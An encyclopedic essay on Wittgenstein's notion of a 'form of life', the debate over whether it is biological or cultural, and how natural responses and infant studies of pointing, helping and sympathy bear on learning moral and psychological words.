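# Wittgenstein's "form of life" and the shared biology and upbringing behind moral understanding

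## What Wittgenstein meant by a form of life

"Form of life" (in German, *Lebensform*) is a term from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. It means the shared background of reactions, activities and practices that gives people's words and actions their sense. Wittgenstein used it mainly when discussing language, mathematics and psychology, and two later philosophers, Stanley Cavell and John McDowell, applied the idea to ethics. On this view, people can learn from a few examples what is cruel, fair or owed to a friend because they already respond alike and have grown up in common practices. How widely people share this basis for moral understanding depends on whether a form of life belongs to the whole human species or to a particular culture, in which case even neighbours might not share one.

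The main text is Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (PI; fourth edition, 2009), which his literary executors first published in 1953. Scholars cite it by numbered remark. The first editors added a second part, which comes from a separate collection that Wittgenstein had not finished. For that reason, the fourth edition prints it under its own title, *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment* (PPF).

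### The builders' language

In his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Wittgenstein held that all propositions have one general form and that each describes how things stand. He came to think this was a mistake. The *Investigations* opens by attacking a related picture, in which every word names an object and the object is its meaning. Wittgenstein responds to that picture by describing a very small language. A builder works with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams. When he calls out "Slab!", his assistant brings him a slab. The two men have only four words, one for each type of building material, and Wittgenstein asks the reader to treat this as a complete language.

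Suppose a builder tries to teach his assistant the word "slab" by saying it while pointing at a slab. Williams's 2024 essay *The Human Form of Life* explains that pointing leaves open whether the word stands for the object or one of its properties, and whether it applies to this one thing or to everything of its kind. The way the two men use the word in their work settles this, and the assistant has understood if he brings the right stone. Perissinotto's *Whether and How the Wittgensteinian Notion of Form of Life Should Matter* draws attention to a passage in the *Brown Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated in 1934–35. There he says that adults teach a child such a language by training the child with examples, rewards and punishments, much as people train an animal.

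Wittgenstein uses *language-game* to mean language together with "the actions into which it is woven". Examples include the builders' calls, giving orders, asking questions, telling stories, promising, apologising and comforting someone. Just as a move in chess is a move only within a game of chess, a man who shouts "Slab!" in an empty field has not ordered anything. Calling these activities games does not imply that nothing is at stake in them.

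Using a word also requires *criteria*, the things we go by in saying that something is so. In the *Blue Book*, an earlier set of dictated notes, Wittgenstein separates criteria from symptoms with a medical example. If doctors define a throat disease by the bacillus that causes it, finding the bacillus is the criterion for the disease. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the disease. For words like "pain" or "grief", the criteria lie in what people do and say, over time and in particular surroundings. Moyal-Sharrock (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*, quotes his remark that grief is a pattern which recurs, with variations, in the weave of our life. If someone's expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, we would not find the pattern of sorrow or the pattern of joy.

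Criteria are of little use unless the people who use them mostly make the same judgments. Wittgenstein calls this *agreement in judgments*. People do apply "grief", "red" and "a metre long" to largely the same cases. They never explicitly agreed to do so, and their agreement is not a further opinion they share.

### Where the expression occurs

Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, counts only three uses of the expression in the *Investigations* proper, at §§19, 23 and 241, and warns against treating it as the book's central idea. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, counts five because she includes two remarks from PPF. Wittgenstein did not coin the expression. Boncompagni's *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* (2022) shows that naturalists had used *Lebensform* for kinds of organism and writers on society for manners and customs, and that the word was most popular in the 1930s, when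 Wittgenstein took it up. A German reader of the time could have understood it in either sense.

In §19 Wittgenstein imagines a language that consists only of orders and reports in battle, and another of only questions and expressions for yes and no. He adds that "to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life". Hacker doubts that anyone can coherently imagine the battle language. Its speakers would have to hunt, cook and make their weapons in silence, and it is hard to see why someone who can shout "Look out!" in a fight would not shout it on a hunt. Hacker thinks this weakness is harmless. It may even help Wittgenstein, since the doubts begin as soon as one tries to describe how the speakers live.

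In §23, Wittgenstein describes the variety of language-games, with new ones coming into existence and old ones dropping out of use. He says he chose the word "language-game" to stress that speaking is "part of an activity, or a form of life". Moyal-Sharrock emphasizes "part of". Calling for an ambulance is part of some forms of life but is not itself a form of life, which must include a great many connected ways of acting.

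Wittgenstein's drafts show what he meant when he first used the word *Lebensform*. Boncompagni traces §19 back to a passage in the *Brown Book* about a tribe with no common word for light blue and dark blue. The tribe calls one "Cambridge" and the other "Oxford", and a member asked what the two have in common would be inclined to answer "Nothing". Wittgenstein wrote there that to imagine such a language is to imagine a culture. When he reworked the passage in German in 1936, he replaced "culture" with *Lebensform*. A few years later, correcting an English translation by his pupil Rush Rhees, he accepted "way of living", and at §23 he added "of human beings".

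### Agreement, and what measuring has to do with it

In the remarks leading up to §241, Wittgenstein discusses what it is to follow a rule, and why the words "add two" do not by themselves rule out a pupil's writing 1004 after 1000. In §241 an objector asks whether human agreement therefore decides what is true and what is false. Wittgenstein replies that what is true or false is what people *say*, and that people agree in the language they use. This is "agreement not in opinions, but rather in form of life".

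In *Gesturing Towards The Contingent*, Hertzberg describes two mechanics looking at a car that will not start. One blames the fuel supply and the other the ignition. They differ in opinion but agree on how to find out who is right, which shows that they mean the same things by their words. If they could find no such common ground at any level, we might conclude that they did not share a language. A quarrel about fairness can have the same structure. Two sisters may disagree about whether their father was unfair to leave the house to one of them. They can have this dispute because both count similar things as relevant, such as who nursed him and what he had promised.

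This kind of agreement also does not require people to do the same thing. Hertzberg describes two people harvesting apples, one throwing them down from a ladder and the other catching them in a sheet. Their actions differ but fit together. He suggests that "alignment" would sometimes be a clearer translation of Wittgenstein's *Übereinstimmung* than "agreement".

In §242, Wittgenstein adds that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions, and he explains this by a comparison with measuring. Hacker sets out the comparison in stages. People might all point at a ruler and agree that it is one metre long, but this is useless unless they also agree to measure by laying the ruler along the object and reading off the length. This second agreement is already an agreement in what people do. Even a common method is not enough. If everyone measured in the same way but no two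 people ever got the same result, the practice of measuring would die out and "metre" would lose its use. So a certain constancy in the results is part of what makes the activity measuring.

The need for agreement in judgments does not make truth a matter of votes. Wittgenstein notes that it "seems to abolish logic" but denies that it does, because describing a method of measurement is different from obtaining a result. The practice of measuring depends on general agreement, but that agreement does not determine the length of a table. We find the length with a ruler, and everyone in the room may be wrong about it. Likewise, if agreement in judgments gives "cruel" its sense, a whole village can still be wrong about whether a certain punishment is cruel. But if the villagers disagreed at random about every case, they would no longer have the word.

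The constancy of measurement also depends on physical conditions. Williams points out that a metre stick must not shrink or bend, and that using one requires a hand that can grip, an eye that coordinates with the hand, and a body that can stoop. Measuring serves a cultural purpose, in tailoring or architecture for instance, but its technique involves the body from the start.

Hertzberg finds it unclear what "agreement in definitions" could mean in §242, since people have hardly ever heard definitions of most of the words they use. If Wittgenstein meant an implicit agreement that shows in how people use a word, then it no longer contrasts with agreement in judgments. Hacker's reading partly answers this, because it takes Wittgenstein to count any explanation of meaning as a definition, including pointing at a sample. This makes sense of the phrase but perhaps not of the contrast, because people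 who accept the same samples must still take them in the same way. Parents explain a moral word such as "unkind" by saying "that was unkind" when a child does something unkind, and whether they and the child agree on its meaning then depends almost entirely on whether the child comes to judge new cases as they do.

### "The given" and "something animal"

The best-known of the remarks is in PPF §345. Wittgenstein has been considering calculation with pen and paper. If ink and paper changed in strange ways, we could not calculate with them, but we could discover the changes only by relying on memory and other means of calculation. He asks how we would test those in turn. The testing stops somewhere, and he then writes: "What has to be accepted, the given, is – one might say – forms of life."

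In an earlier version of the remark, from 1946, Wittgenstein mentions that we punish certain actions, give orders, describe colours and take an interest in the feelings of others. He also tries "facts of living" as an alternative to "forms of life". At least two of his examples, punishing and caring what others feel, are part of moral life, which gives some support to Cavell's and McDowell's extension of the idea. But Hertzberg is right that Wittgenstein was mostly concerned with how people describe and classify things, and much less with what they cherish or strive for.

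Some critics have read the word "accepted" in Wittgenstein's remark as advice to leave society as it is. Perissinotto argues that Wittgenstein is contrasting accepting these facts of living with explaining them, particularly by reducing them to supposedly deeper physical or biological facts. Hertzberg adds that the person who has to accept them is the philosopher who wants to know what sharing a language consists in. Empiricists had used "the given" to mean private sense experience, but Wittgenstein uses it to mean something people do together in public, such as comparing colours.

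The last passage comes from *On Certainty*, notes that Wittgenstein was still writing in 1951, the year he died. He is thinking about how easily someone recognises a chair, with no idea what it would be to doubt it. In §358 he would like to regard this certainty as a form of life and not as something akin to hastiness, but he adds in brackets that this is very badly expressed and probably badly thought as well. In §359 he tries again, wanting to conceive of the certainty as lying beyond being justified or unjustified, "as it were, as something animal". Hacker thinks the second attempt is much better and that the expression "form of life" is a hindrance in the first. Moyal-Sharrock holds that certainty that this is a hand is something people have within a form of life, so it cannot itself be one. Wittgenstein's own disclaimer makes §358 weak support for any theory, but Hacker also quotes a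 manuscript remark about a crying child. There Wittgenstein says that anything resembling pretence at that stage would be an animal pretence, "a form of life", and tries "an instinctive action" as an alternative. Hacker takes "form of life" to mean no more there than a form of animal behaviour. Both passages offer some support for a biological interpretation.

### One human form or many

The American philosopher Newton Garver argued in *This Complicated Form of Life* (1994) that all human beings share a single, biological form of life. On this reading, when Wittgenstein uses the plural, he is thinking of the forms of life of other animals, such as dogs and cattle. Garver took his title from PPF §1, where Wittgenstein asks whether only those who can talk can hope, and answers that the manifestations of hope are "modifications of this complicated form of life". The word "this" does seem to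 refer to the life of talking creatures in general. Garver also cited six passages in the *Investigations* that led him to connect forms of life with natural history.

Moyal-Sharrock raises two objections to Garver. The first is that he equates the human form of life with the common behaviour of mankind, which leaves out the world in which people behave, where mountains do not spring up in half an hour and cats do not grow on trees. The second is that he makes the capacity for language the mark of the human, and language brings in the culture he wanted to keep out. This second objection has more force against the word "biological" than against Garver's position as a whole, since by Boncompagni's account his natural history also covers the cultural side of human behaviour. The *Brown Book* is a harder problem for Garver, because he claimed that identifying forms of life with cultures has no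 basis whatsoever in the text, and "culture" is the word there that *Lebensform* replaced.

Gordon Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, in their commentary on the *Investigations*, argued the opposite, that there are many human forms of life and that they belong to cultures and epochs. The *Brown Book* draft is their best evidence. Hacker also cites the plural "forms of life" in PPF §345 and a notebook in which Wittgenstein asks how we come to apply rules in agreement, and answers that we do so through training, drill and "the forms of our lives". Hacker adds that what Wittgenstein calls natural is often natural only for people with a certain schooling. Some societies have counted "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many", and nothing in human biology makes it natural to go on to 1001 and 1002. Wittgenstein himself includes giving orders, telling stories and having a chat in our natural history, alongside walking and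 eating.

Hacker also denies that we must be unable to understand other people's concepts. Wittgenstein asks anyone who thinks our concepts are the only right ones to imagine that some very general facts of nature were different, and predicts that other concepts will then seem natural. An elastic ruler, for example, seems less absurd once one considers that people use exchange rates every day to measure value with a unit that changes. Hacker says that the question of how many forms of life there are has no answer without a context. He is sure that the Elizabethans did not share ours, but he declines to say in general whether all English-speaking peoples share one.

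Baker and Hacker argue that since the notion of a form of life is not primarily biological, no form of life is common to the species. This inference is the weak point in their argument. Moyal-Sharrock replies that part of our second nature (the habits that upbringing makes as immediate as inborn ones) is common to everyone. All peoples acquire a language, for example, though only some acquire algebra or parliamentary elections.

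Moyal-Sharrock's own position, which follows Gertrude Conway's *Wittgenstein on Foundations* (1989), is that there is one human form of life and, within it, many forms of human life. People everywhere take for granted that humans need air and food, feel pain, talk and live in communities, but only some take for granted that there is a God, or that one can read the future in a chicken's entrails. Moyal-Sharrock illustrates both levels with the words "Don't cry". They make sense at all because human beings sometimes cry, but people in one culture say them to console the bereaved, and people in another say them to teach a boy how men behave.

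Moyal-Sharrock relies most on PI §206, where Wittgenstein says that the common behaviour of mankind is the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language. In lectures he called it an immensely important fact about human beings that someone who has been told "This is red" will fetch a red book when asked. He also wrote that people who had learned from early youth to express no feeling would have nothing human about them. These passages show that Wittgenstein believed humans share a way of behaving and that understanding depends on it. The evidence that he called this a "form of life" is weaker, because none of the passages contains the expression, and Moyal-Sharrock herself cites the commentator Oswald Hanfling's observation that Wittgenstein nowhere writes "the human form of life".

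### Cavell's two axes

Cavell had reached a similar view in "Declining Decline", an essay of the late 1980s. He distinguishes an *ethnological* or horizontal sense of "form of life" from a *biological* or vertical one. Mulhall (2026) illustrates both in *Response to Cahill*. The difference between a coronation and an inauguration is horizontal, because both are human arrangements. The difference between poking at one's food with a fork and pawing or pecking at it is vertical, because it separates human life from the lives of other creatures. Cavell's evidence is the kinds of reminder Wittgenstein gives. He thought readers had noticed the social ones but overlooked how often Wittgenstein appeals to what is natural to human beings.

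Cavell describes the biological and social sides of a form of life as axes rather than layers. Laugier, in *Wittgenstein. Ordinary Language as Lifeform*, quotes a late sentence in which he describes an "irreducibly" horizontal axis crossing an "irreducibly" vertical one. Eating with a fork differs from pecking on the vertical axis and from eating with chopsticks on the horizontal one. As Mulhall reads him, Cavell thinks that every expression of human nature takes some social form and that every social form expresses human nature.

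Kevin Cahill, a philosopher at Bergen, disputes this. In a book on culture, he complained that Cavell treats the ethnological side as conventional and so as *merely* horizontal. Mulhall answers that Cavell does neither. Cavell attributes the view that social life is mere convention to readers who forget the biological axis. Such readers think we agree *to* something, as in a contract, when Wittgenstein meant that we agree *in* something, as when people are in tune.

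In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell describes the deep conventions of human life as "those exigencies of conduct and feeling which all humans share", and contrasts them with the arrangements that a particular culture has found convenient. Cahill (2026), in *Response to Mulhall*, cannot think of any philosopher who takes cultural practice seriously and would describe it as a matter of convenience. How far apart people stand when they talk varies between cultures, but he thinks it goes deeper than convenience. He borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who points out that sickle-cell anaemia is not universal but we can still learn something about human genetics from it. Cahill also questions Mulhall's claim that, on Cavell's view, we may mistake a contingent arrangement for a human necessity. He asks how anyone could recognise that mistake without knowing, independently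 of any culture, what is humanly necessary, which no one can know if the two axes are inseparable.

Cahill has the stronger reading of the 1979 passage, because Cavell uses the word "convenient" there and does not qualify it. The late sentence that Laugier quotes gives some support to both sides. Cavell calls the horizontal axis "ethnological or conventional", which Cahill could cite, but he also calls it irreducible, which a mere convenience would not be. Mulhall had already offered a modest reply to the worry about necessity, that we settle such questions case by case, in conversation with others, and may have to revise the answer. This is less than a criterion, though it may be all that anyone has. The question matters a good deal for ethics. If customs were only conveniences, an outsider could learn a people's notion of hospitality or disgrace the way a driver learns which side of the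 road to use. If they go as deep as Cahill thinks, the outsider has to learn to see and feel differently.

### A reminder rather than a theory

Boncompagni thinks all sides of the dispute expect too much of the expression. She sees "form of life" as a methodological tool, which Wittgenstein uses to remind philosophers that speaking is bound up with being the particular animals we are and with belonging to communities that have habits, norms and schooling. On her reading, he was not offering an account of what a form of life consists of. This would explain why he never defined the term and moved between singular and plural without comment. It also fits his habit of inventing tribes, which would be useless as data for studying actual cultures. Boncompagni cites a 1940 note in which Wittgenstein says that looking at things ethnologically does not turn philosophy into ethnology and only means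 taking up a position well outside, so as to see more objectively.

Perissinotto broadly agrees with her and remarks that it is very hard to find a passage in which Wittgenstein even asks whether there is one form of life or many, or whether forms of life are natural or cultural. Hertzberg goes further and says that the dispute over biology versus culture may be spurious. How a natural need shows itself depends on the society, and every society has to accommodate natural needs.

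Williams compares Boncompagni's version of "form of life" to a flashlight, and objects that an expression cannot direct anyone's attention unless it means something. When a grocer reads "apples" on an order, reaches into the bin and takes out five, his reaching and grasping are animal movements and his reading is part of a culture, yet he does one thing. Williams thinks Wittgenstein's appeal to a form of life has to explain how that unity is possible, and directing attention to it does not explain it. She also complains that Boncompagni recommends openness to other ways of living, real or imagined, without saying which of them deserve it. She cites against such openness Wittgenstein's remark in *On Certainty* about people who believe that one can get to the moon: "they are wrong and we know it". The example is a poor one now, because two astronauts walked on the moon eighteen years later.

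Her main objection is a good one, but it proves less than she wants. An expression can have an ordinary meaning, such as "way of living", without standing for something whose ingredients a philosopher must list. Boncompagni can say this and keep her view. But she cannot then use the expression to decide whether a particular creature shares our form of life, because a reminder to look at the surroundings of our words does not tell us which surroundings are indispensable. Williams does take a position on this. She holds that there is one human form of life in the sense that matters to her, and that language pervades all of it. A child who learns "ball" from an adult, while both look at the ball and at each other, is learning what the thing is, not attaching a label to something already familiar.

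### What two beings would have to share

On Garver's reading, two beings share a form of life if they belong to the same species and that species has language. A Roman senator and a Siberian hunter share one, whatever their upbringing, and no other animal shares it with them. If moral understanding depends on this shared background, then peoples who disagree about morality still have that background in common, and upbringing matters mainly because it gives people a language.

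For Baker and Hacker, two beings would need the same practices, and a language that is part of them, to share a form of life, so the senator and the hunter might well not share one. Species matters only indirectly. Baker and Hacker include shared natural responses in a form of life and say that it rests on very general facts of nature, and a creature with quite different responses could hardly take part in the practices. On their view, sharing is also a matter of degree, and whether two beings count as sharing a form of life depends on the purpose of the question.

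For Conway and Moyal-Sharrock, common human behaviour is enough for two people to begin to understand each other. To go further, one must become able to take up the other's perspective, but this doesn't require joining the other's way of life, just as an unbeliever can come to understand a prayer. Cavell would require both a shared nature and some shared social expression of it, but he would not treat them as separate requirements, since neither is ever found without the other. People have to judge as they go whether a strange way of living is human enough for our words to apply to it.

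Williams requires a body that can master the techniques on which the use of words depends, and a first language learned from people who already speak one. Boncompagni's reading yields no general requirement. On that reading, we have to take words such as "hope", "promise" and "remorse" one at a time and ask what must be in place in a life before anyone could sensibly apply the word there. The list may be longer for "remorse" than for "fear".

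## Natural responses that teaching relies on

A *natural response* is a reaction people have without being taught, such as crying out in pain or turning to comfort someone hurt. A small child who shrinks from a growling dog is afraid, although she has no word for fear. Wittgenstein held that some words grow out of such reactions, and that adults start from them when they teach a child to talk. Moral teaching seems to start there too, since it would be hard to explain "cruel" to a child who was indifferent to every cry. Remorse has no such early form, because only someone who can think about what she has done can regret it. How much of this behaviour is untaught is a question for developmental psychology, where some of the best-known findings have recently come into doubt.

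### Crying and the words that replace it

In PI §244 Wittgenstein asks how words refer to sensations, and turns this into a question about how people learn such words. In one possibility he describes, a child hurts himself and cries, and adults talk to him and teach him exclamations and later sentences, so that they "teach the child new pain-behaviour". A toddler who used to howl over a grazed knee learns to say "Ow!" and later "My knee hurts".

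An imagined objector asks whether "pain" then really means crying. Wittgenstein answers that the words replace crying and do not describe it. If "My knee hurts" described crying, it would be false whenever the speaker wasn't crying, and he could check it in a mirror. Like a cry, the sentence expresses pain and brings someone over, but it also specifies where the pain is. Wittgenstein did not think that all talk about one's own feelings works this way. "I'm afraid", for example, may be a cry of fear, a reluctant confession or an observation about one's present state (PPF §§72–74).

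In PI §257, Wittgenstein considers what would happen if human beings never groaned or grimaced. An objector says that no one could then teach a child the word "toothache". Wittgenstein supposes that the child is a genius who invents a name for the sensation himself, then asks what the child has done, since naming makes sense only where a language already has a place for the name. Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, reads the remarks leading up to this one as an attack on the Cartesian picture of the mind as an inner arena that each person inspects alone. A child who labeled something in this arena would have no way to settle what counts as the same feeling again. Williams allows that a child can make up a few words unaided, such as "wawa" for a pacifier, but no more.

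The reactions must also be common. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Coming to Language*, points out that no word could develop from one person's tic, whereas nearly everyone smiles when glad and jumps when startled. She disagrees with the psychologist Derek Montgomery, who thinks infants have communicative goals before they speak and later use words to pursue them. She thinks an infant's first cries only express something, and that the infant learns later to direct its crying at people. She is probably right about newborns, but this makes little difference to §244, because a child old enough to learn "Ow!" has been crying *at* people for many months.

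### Tending someone else's pain

*Zettel* is a collection of remarks that Wittgenstein cut out of his typescripts and kept in a box. In §540 he adds that tending the place where *someone else* hurts is also primitive behaviour. He explains in §541 that "primitive" means the behaviour comes before language, that a language-game rests on it, and that it is the prototype of a way of thinking and not the result of thought.

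Wittgenstein rejects the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in the nineteenth century. According to Mill, I know that I groan when I am in pain, so when another man groans I conclude that he is probably in pain too, and I help him because of that conclusion. Wittgenstein replies in §537 that people who look after a groaning man draw no such conclusion, so we can drop the analogy. In §542 he says that this kind of explanation has things the wrong way round. He writes in §545 that being sure someone is in pain, and doubting it, are instinctive ways of behaving towards other people, and that our language extends them.

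Two of Wittgenstein's examples make this easier to accept. In *Zettel* §546, a man sticks a needle into himself whenever he says he is not sure whether someone else is in pain, so that he can be certain what he is doubting. The needle gives him a pain, but he needs the *concept* of pain, which he could have without hurting at all. In PPF §30, a doctor asks how a patient is feeling and the nurse says, "He is groaning." They may then give him more painkiller without first considering, even tacitly, whether the groaning is genuine. If the nurse has reason to think the patient is after morphine, she does have a doubt, and she will look for signs that he is pretending. She can do this because she already knows what it is to respond to groans in the usual way.

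In some notes from the 1930s, which Moyal-Sharrock quotes, Wittgenstein describes the most primitive form of the language-game as "a reaction of sympathy or something of the sort". On his view, a child learns the word "hurt" while adults are blowing on knees and fetching plasters. She learns it partly from these responses to suffering, so she does not start out as a neutral observer who needs an argument for caring. On the analogy view, by contrast, she first learns to detect pain in others and must then find out separately why it should concern her.

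### An attitude towards a soul

In PPF §22 Wittgenstein writes that his attitude towards another person is "an attitude towards a soul", and denies that he is of the *opinion* that the person has one. He has just remarked that he can say "I believe that he is suffering", but would be reluctant to say "I believe that he isn't an automaton". If I told someone who knows my friend that he is not an automaton, I would at most be telling her that he never behaves like a machine. The German word *Seele* can mean either "soul" or "mind", and Wittgenstein does not mean a hidden thing inside the body. Three remarks later he calls the human body the best picture of the human soul.

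Peter Winch, a British philosopher, took the title of "Eine Einstellung zur Seele" (1980) from Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that the person has one. People hold opinions on evidence, with more or less confidence, and give them up when the evidence changes. Winch argued that we do not decide to have this attitude, and that it does not rest on a prior belief about what goes on in other people. He drew on Simone Weil's essay about the *Iliad*, in which she observes that stepping aside for a passer-by is not like stepping round a billboard. We also get up, walk about and sit down differently when there is a visitor in the room, without first working out that the visitor has a mind. These small examples show that a person's presence affects how we move before any question of duty arises.

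*All Souls*, a chapter on the same remark, distinguishes two ways of reading it. On the first, the attitude is more basic than any opinion. I must already treat my visitor as someone who could be bored before I can wonder whether he is. The second is close to Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which is treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will do. We can drop such a stance when we find a better way to predict. Winch's examples fit the first reading better, because we don't make way for a stranger in order to predict what he will do.

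Wittgenstein also imagined people without this attitude. In *Zettel* §528, a nation intends to enslave a tribe, and its government and scientists announce that the tribe's people have no souls. The masters still pay attention when the slaves complain of pain or seem dejected, because they want them fit for work. If one master suggests that the slaves must have some kind of soul, the others laugh at him. The masters recognize the signs of suffering but treat them only as faults to be fixed. Weil describes something similar in the *Iliad*, where the victors move among the defeated as if nobody were there.

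Natural responses are not all kind. Small children hit each other, and people of any age may recoil from a disfigured face. In a 1987 lecture in *Unity*, Winch (2021) takes up the objection that primitive reactions can be immoral as easily as moral. Nothing in §244 or *Zettel* answers this objection, because those remarks concern what gives "pain" its meaning, and a torturer understands that word too. Sympathy may still have a special place in *learning* the word, since it is hard to see how adults who only ever laughed at a crying child could teach him to tell them where it hurts. But this does not give sympathy authority over what anyone ought to do. Parents have to choose which natural responses to encourage and which to discourage, and those choices involve moral judgments.

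### Explanation or reminder

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and a friend of Wittgenstein's, relied heavily on these remarks in "Wittgenstein: The Relation of Language to Instinctive Behaviour" (1982). He held that people graft language onto animal behaviour. His opponents were Noam Chomsky, who thinks children are born with a universal grammar, and Jerry Fodor, who thought they are born with an inner language of thought. Malcolm extended the idea to everyday certainty. A man who signs a cheque does not check his own name, and Malcolm compared this to a squirrel gathering nuts. He thought no psychological word quite describes the man's condition. In his view, it is wrong to say the man knows his name or assumes it, and even "unhesitating" is strained unless there was some reason to expect hesitation.

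*Norman Malcolm's 'Wittgenstein'* (2021), on the blog *In the Space of Reasons*, objects that Malcolm confuses what would be odd to say with what is false. It would be odd to announce that one knows there is a tree straight ahead. But if a defendant claimed not to know there was a tall tree nearby, a barrister could reply that the defendant had been standing in front of it in good light. The objection is sound, and it also applies to pain. A father who picks up his screaming daughter has no reason to say "I know she is in pain", but he does know it. Wittgenstein writes in PI §246 that other people very often know when he is in pain. So the claim that the response comes before belief should mean only that the response does not rest on a belief.

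Moyal-Sharrock sides with Malcolm and says that Wittgenstein had a theory of how children learn language, though she puts "theory" in quotation marks. She can cite good evidence from Wittgenstein, who writes in one note that the origin of the language-game is a reaction, from which more complicated forms develop, and denies in *On Certainty* §475 that language emerged from reasoning. *From Deed to Word* goes further and describes the emergence of language as "simply a seamless extension of action", against those who see an unbridgeable gap between human minds and those of other animals.

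Rush Rhees, one of Wittgenstein's literary executors, criticised Malcolm's paper in a letter to him, later published as *Language as Emerging from Instinctive Behaviour* (Rhees 1997). Rhees warns that it is dangerous to think of instinctive reactions as the foundations of language. Hertzberg took up the same issue in "Primitive Reactions – Logic or Anthropology?" (1992) and favoured logic. On this view, Wittgenstein is reminding us what part a reaction plays in our use of a word, not offering a hypothesis about how the word came to exist. The people who treat a baby's scream as an expression of pain already have the word "pain".

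The wording of §244 supports Rhees and Hertzberg, because "Here is one possibility" would be a strange way to introduce a causal explanation. So does PPF §365, where Wittgenstein says he is not doing natural science or even natural history, since he could just as well invent a natural history for his purposes. *Before language and after* (1998) takes an intermediate position. It agrees that the reactions belong to the structure of language-games and not to their origins, but adds that certain concepts are, by their grammar, supplements to natural behaviour. We would hardly call a word a word for pain if it had no connection with wincing and crying.

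This middle position fits the texts best. It allows Wittgenstein to talk about behaviour before language without committing him to a theory of how concepts form. The facts still matter, because a reminder that adults build on what children already do is wrong if children do no such thing. Evidence about infants could refute Malcolm's explanation, and could also show that Rhees and Hertzberg had misdescribed a practice they thought was familiar.

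### Looking and pointing

An adult who points at a ball relies on the child to look along the arm and past the finger. In PI §185 Wittgenstein mentions a person who naturally reacts to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Pointing would not show him his mistake.

Infants gradually start to follow another person's gaze. Scaife and Bruner (1975), in *The Capacity for Joint Visual Attention in the Infant*, tested 34 infants between 2 and 14 months old. An adult made eye contact with each infant, then turned to look to one side. About 30 per cent of the youngest group, aged 2 to 4 months, looked the same way on at least one of two trials, and by 11 months all of them did. Because infants could have learned to do this over those months, Corkum and Moore (1998), in *The Origins of Joint Visual Attention in Infants*, tried to teach it. They rewarded some infants of 8 to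 9 months with the sight of a moving toy when they followed the adult's gaze, and others when they looked the opposite way. The first group learned to follow the gaze, but the second did not learn to look the opposite way. So experience can strengthen the response, but it builds on a tendency infants already have.

Infants begin pointing at around their first birthday. Liszkowski, Carpenter, Henning and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-Month-Olds Point to Share Attention and Interest*, had puppets pop up in front of 75 infants while an adult reacted to the infants' pointing in one of several ways. When she looked back and forth between the puppet and the child and talked happily about the puppet, the infants pointed on more and more trials. When she looked only at the puppet, or only at the child, they pointed on fewer trials and repeated the gesture more often within a trial, apparently because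 they had not got what they wanted. They seem to have wanted her to look at the puppet with them, not to give it to them. Autistic children often point and follow gaze less than other children of their age, so calling these responses natural cannot mean that everyone has them.

In a later study, *A Prelinguistic Gestural Universal of Human Communication* (2012), Liszkowski and colleagues watched infants and their caregivers in seven very different cultures as they looked at interesting objects together. By 10 to 14 months, infants in all seven pointed, in much the same way and about equally often. This supports the idea that pointing is a response common to the species. But the best predictors of how much an infant pointed were its age and how much its caregiver pointed. Jerome Bruner was right to add that there is a "long road" from following someone's gaze to understanding a phrase like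 "the cream cheese on the top shelf of the fridge".

### Helping and comforting

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 children aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they hardly knew. For example, he dropped a clothes peg and reached for it in vain, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In control trials he threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and on six of the ten tasks the children did what was needed significantly more often when he had a problem than in the control trials. They usually acted within ten seconds, before he looked at them or mentioned the problem. He never rewarded or praised them. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, published by the same researchers two years later, reported that children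 who had received a toy for helping later helped less than children who had received nothing.

Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010), in *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, compared helping with a task and responding to a person's feelings in 65 children aged 18 and 30 months. Both age groups readily helped an adult finish an action, but when she was cold or sad, the 18-month-olds found it much harder to help and needed her to say explicitly what was wrong. Helping was hardest for both groups when they had to give up something of their own. Even so, children show concern for others early. Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow, Wagner and colleagues (1992), in *Development of Concern for Others*, had 27 mothers record how their children responded to distress at home. Hugging, patting and bringing things to the sufferer appeared between the first and second birthdays and became more frequent and varied.

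Toddlers can feel sympathy for someone who shows no distress. In *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking* (2009), Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello had children of 18 and 25 months watch a woman tear up another woman's drawing while the victim kept a neutral expression. These children looked more concerned than those who had seen her tear up a blank sheet, and they were more helpful to the victim afterwards. Wittgenstein's examples involve groans and cries, but this result suggests that children soon come to sympathise with people because of what has happened to them, even without such signs.

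By the time children are 18 months old, adults have often thanked them for handing things back. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants*, Dahl, Satlof-Bedrick, Hammond and colleagues (2017) tested whether such encouragement increases helping. They gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and some of the effect lasted after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference to the older infants. The 18-month-olds in the 2006 experiment helped "spontaneously" in the sense that nobody asked them to at the time, but they may have done so partly because other adults had prompted them earlier.

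### Helpers and hinderers

*Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) seemed to show a response much closer to a moral one, at a much younger age. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each infant both characters. Of the 10-month-olds, 14 out of 16 reached for the helper, and so did all 12 of the 6-month-olds. When the shape had no eyes and did not move by itself, the preference disappeared.

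In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and suggested that infants simply liked whichever character was associated with the bouncing. In their version of the experiment, infants preferred the hinderer if the climber bounced at the bottom. Hamlin replied that the eyes of Scarf's climber were not fixed on the summit, so infants could not easily tell what it was trying to do.

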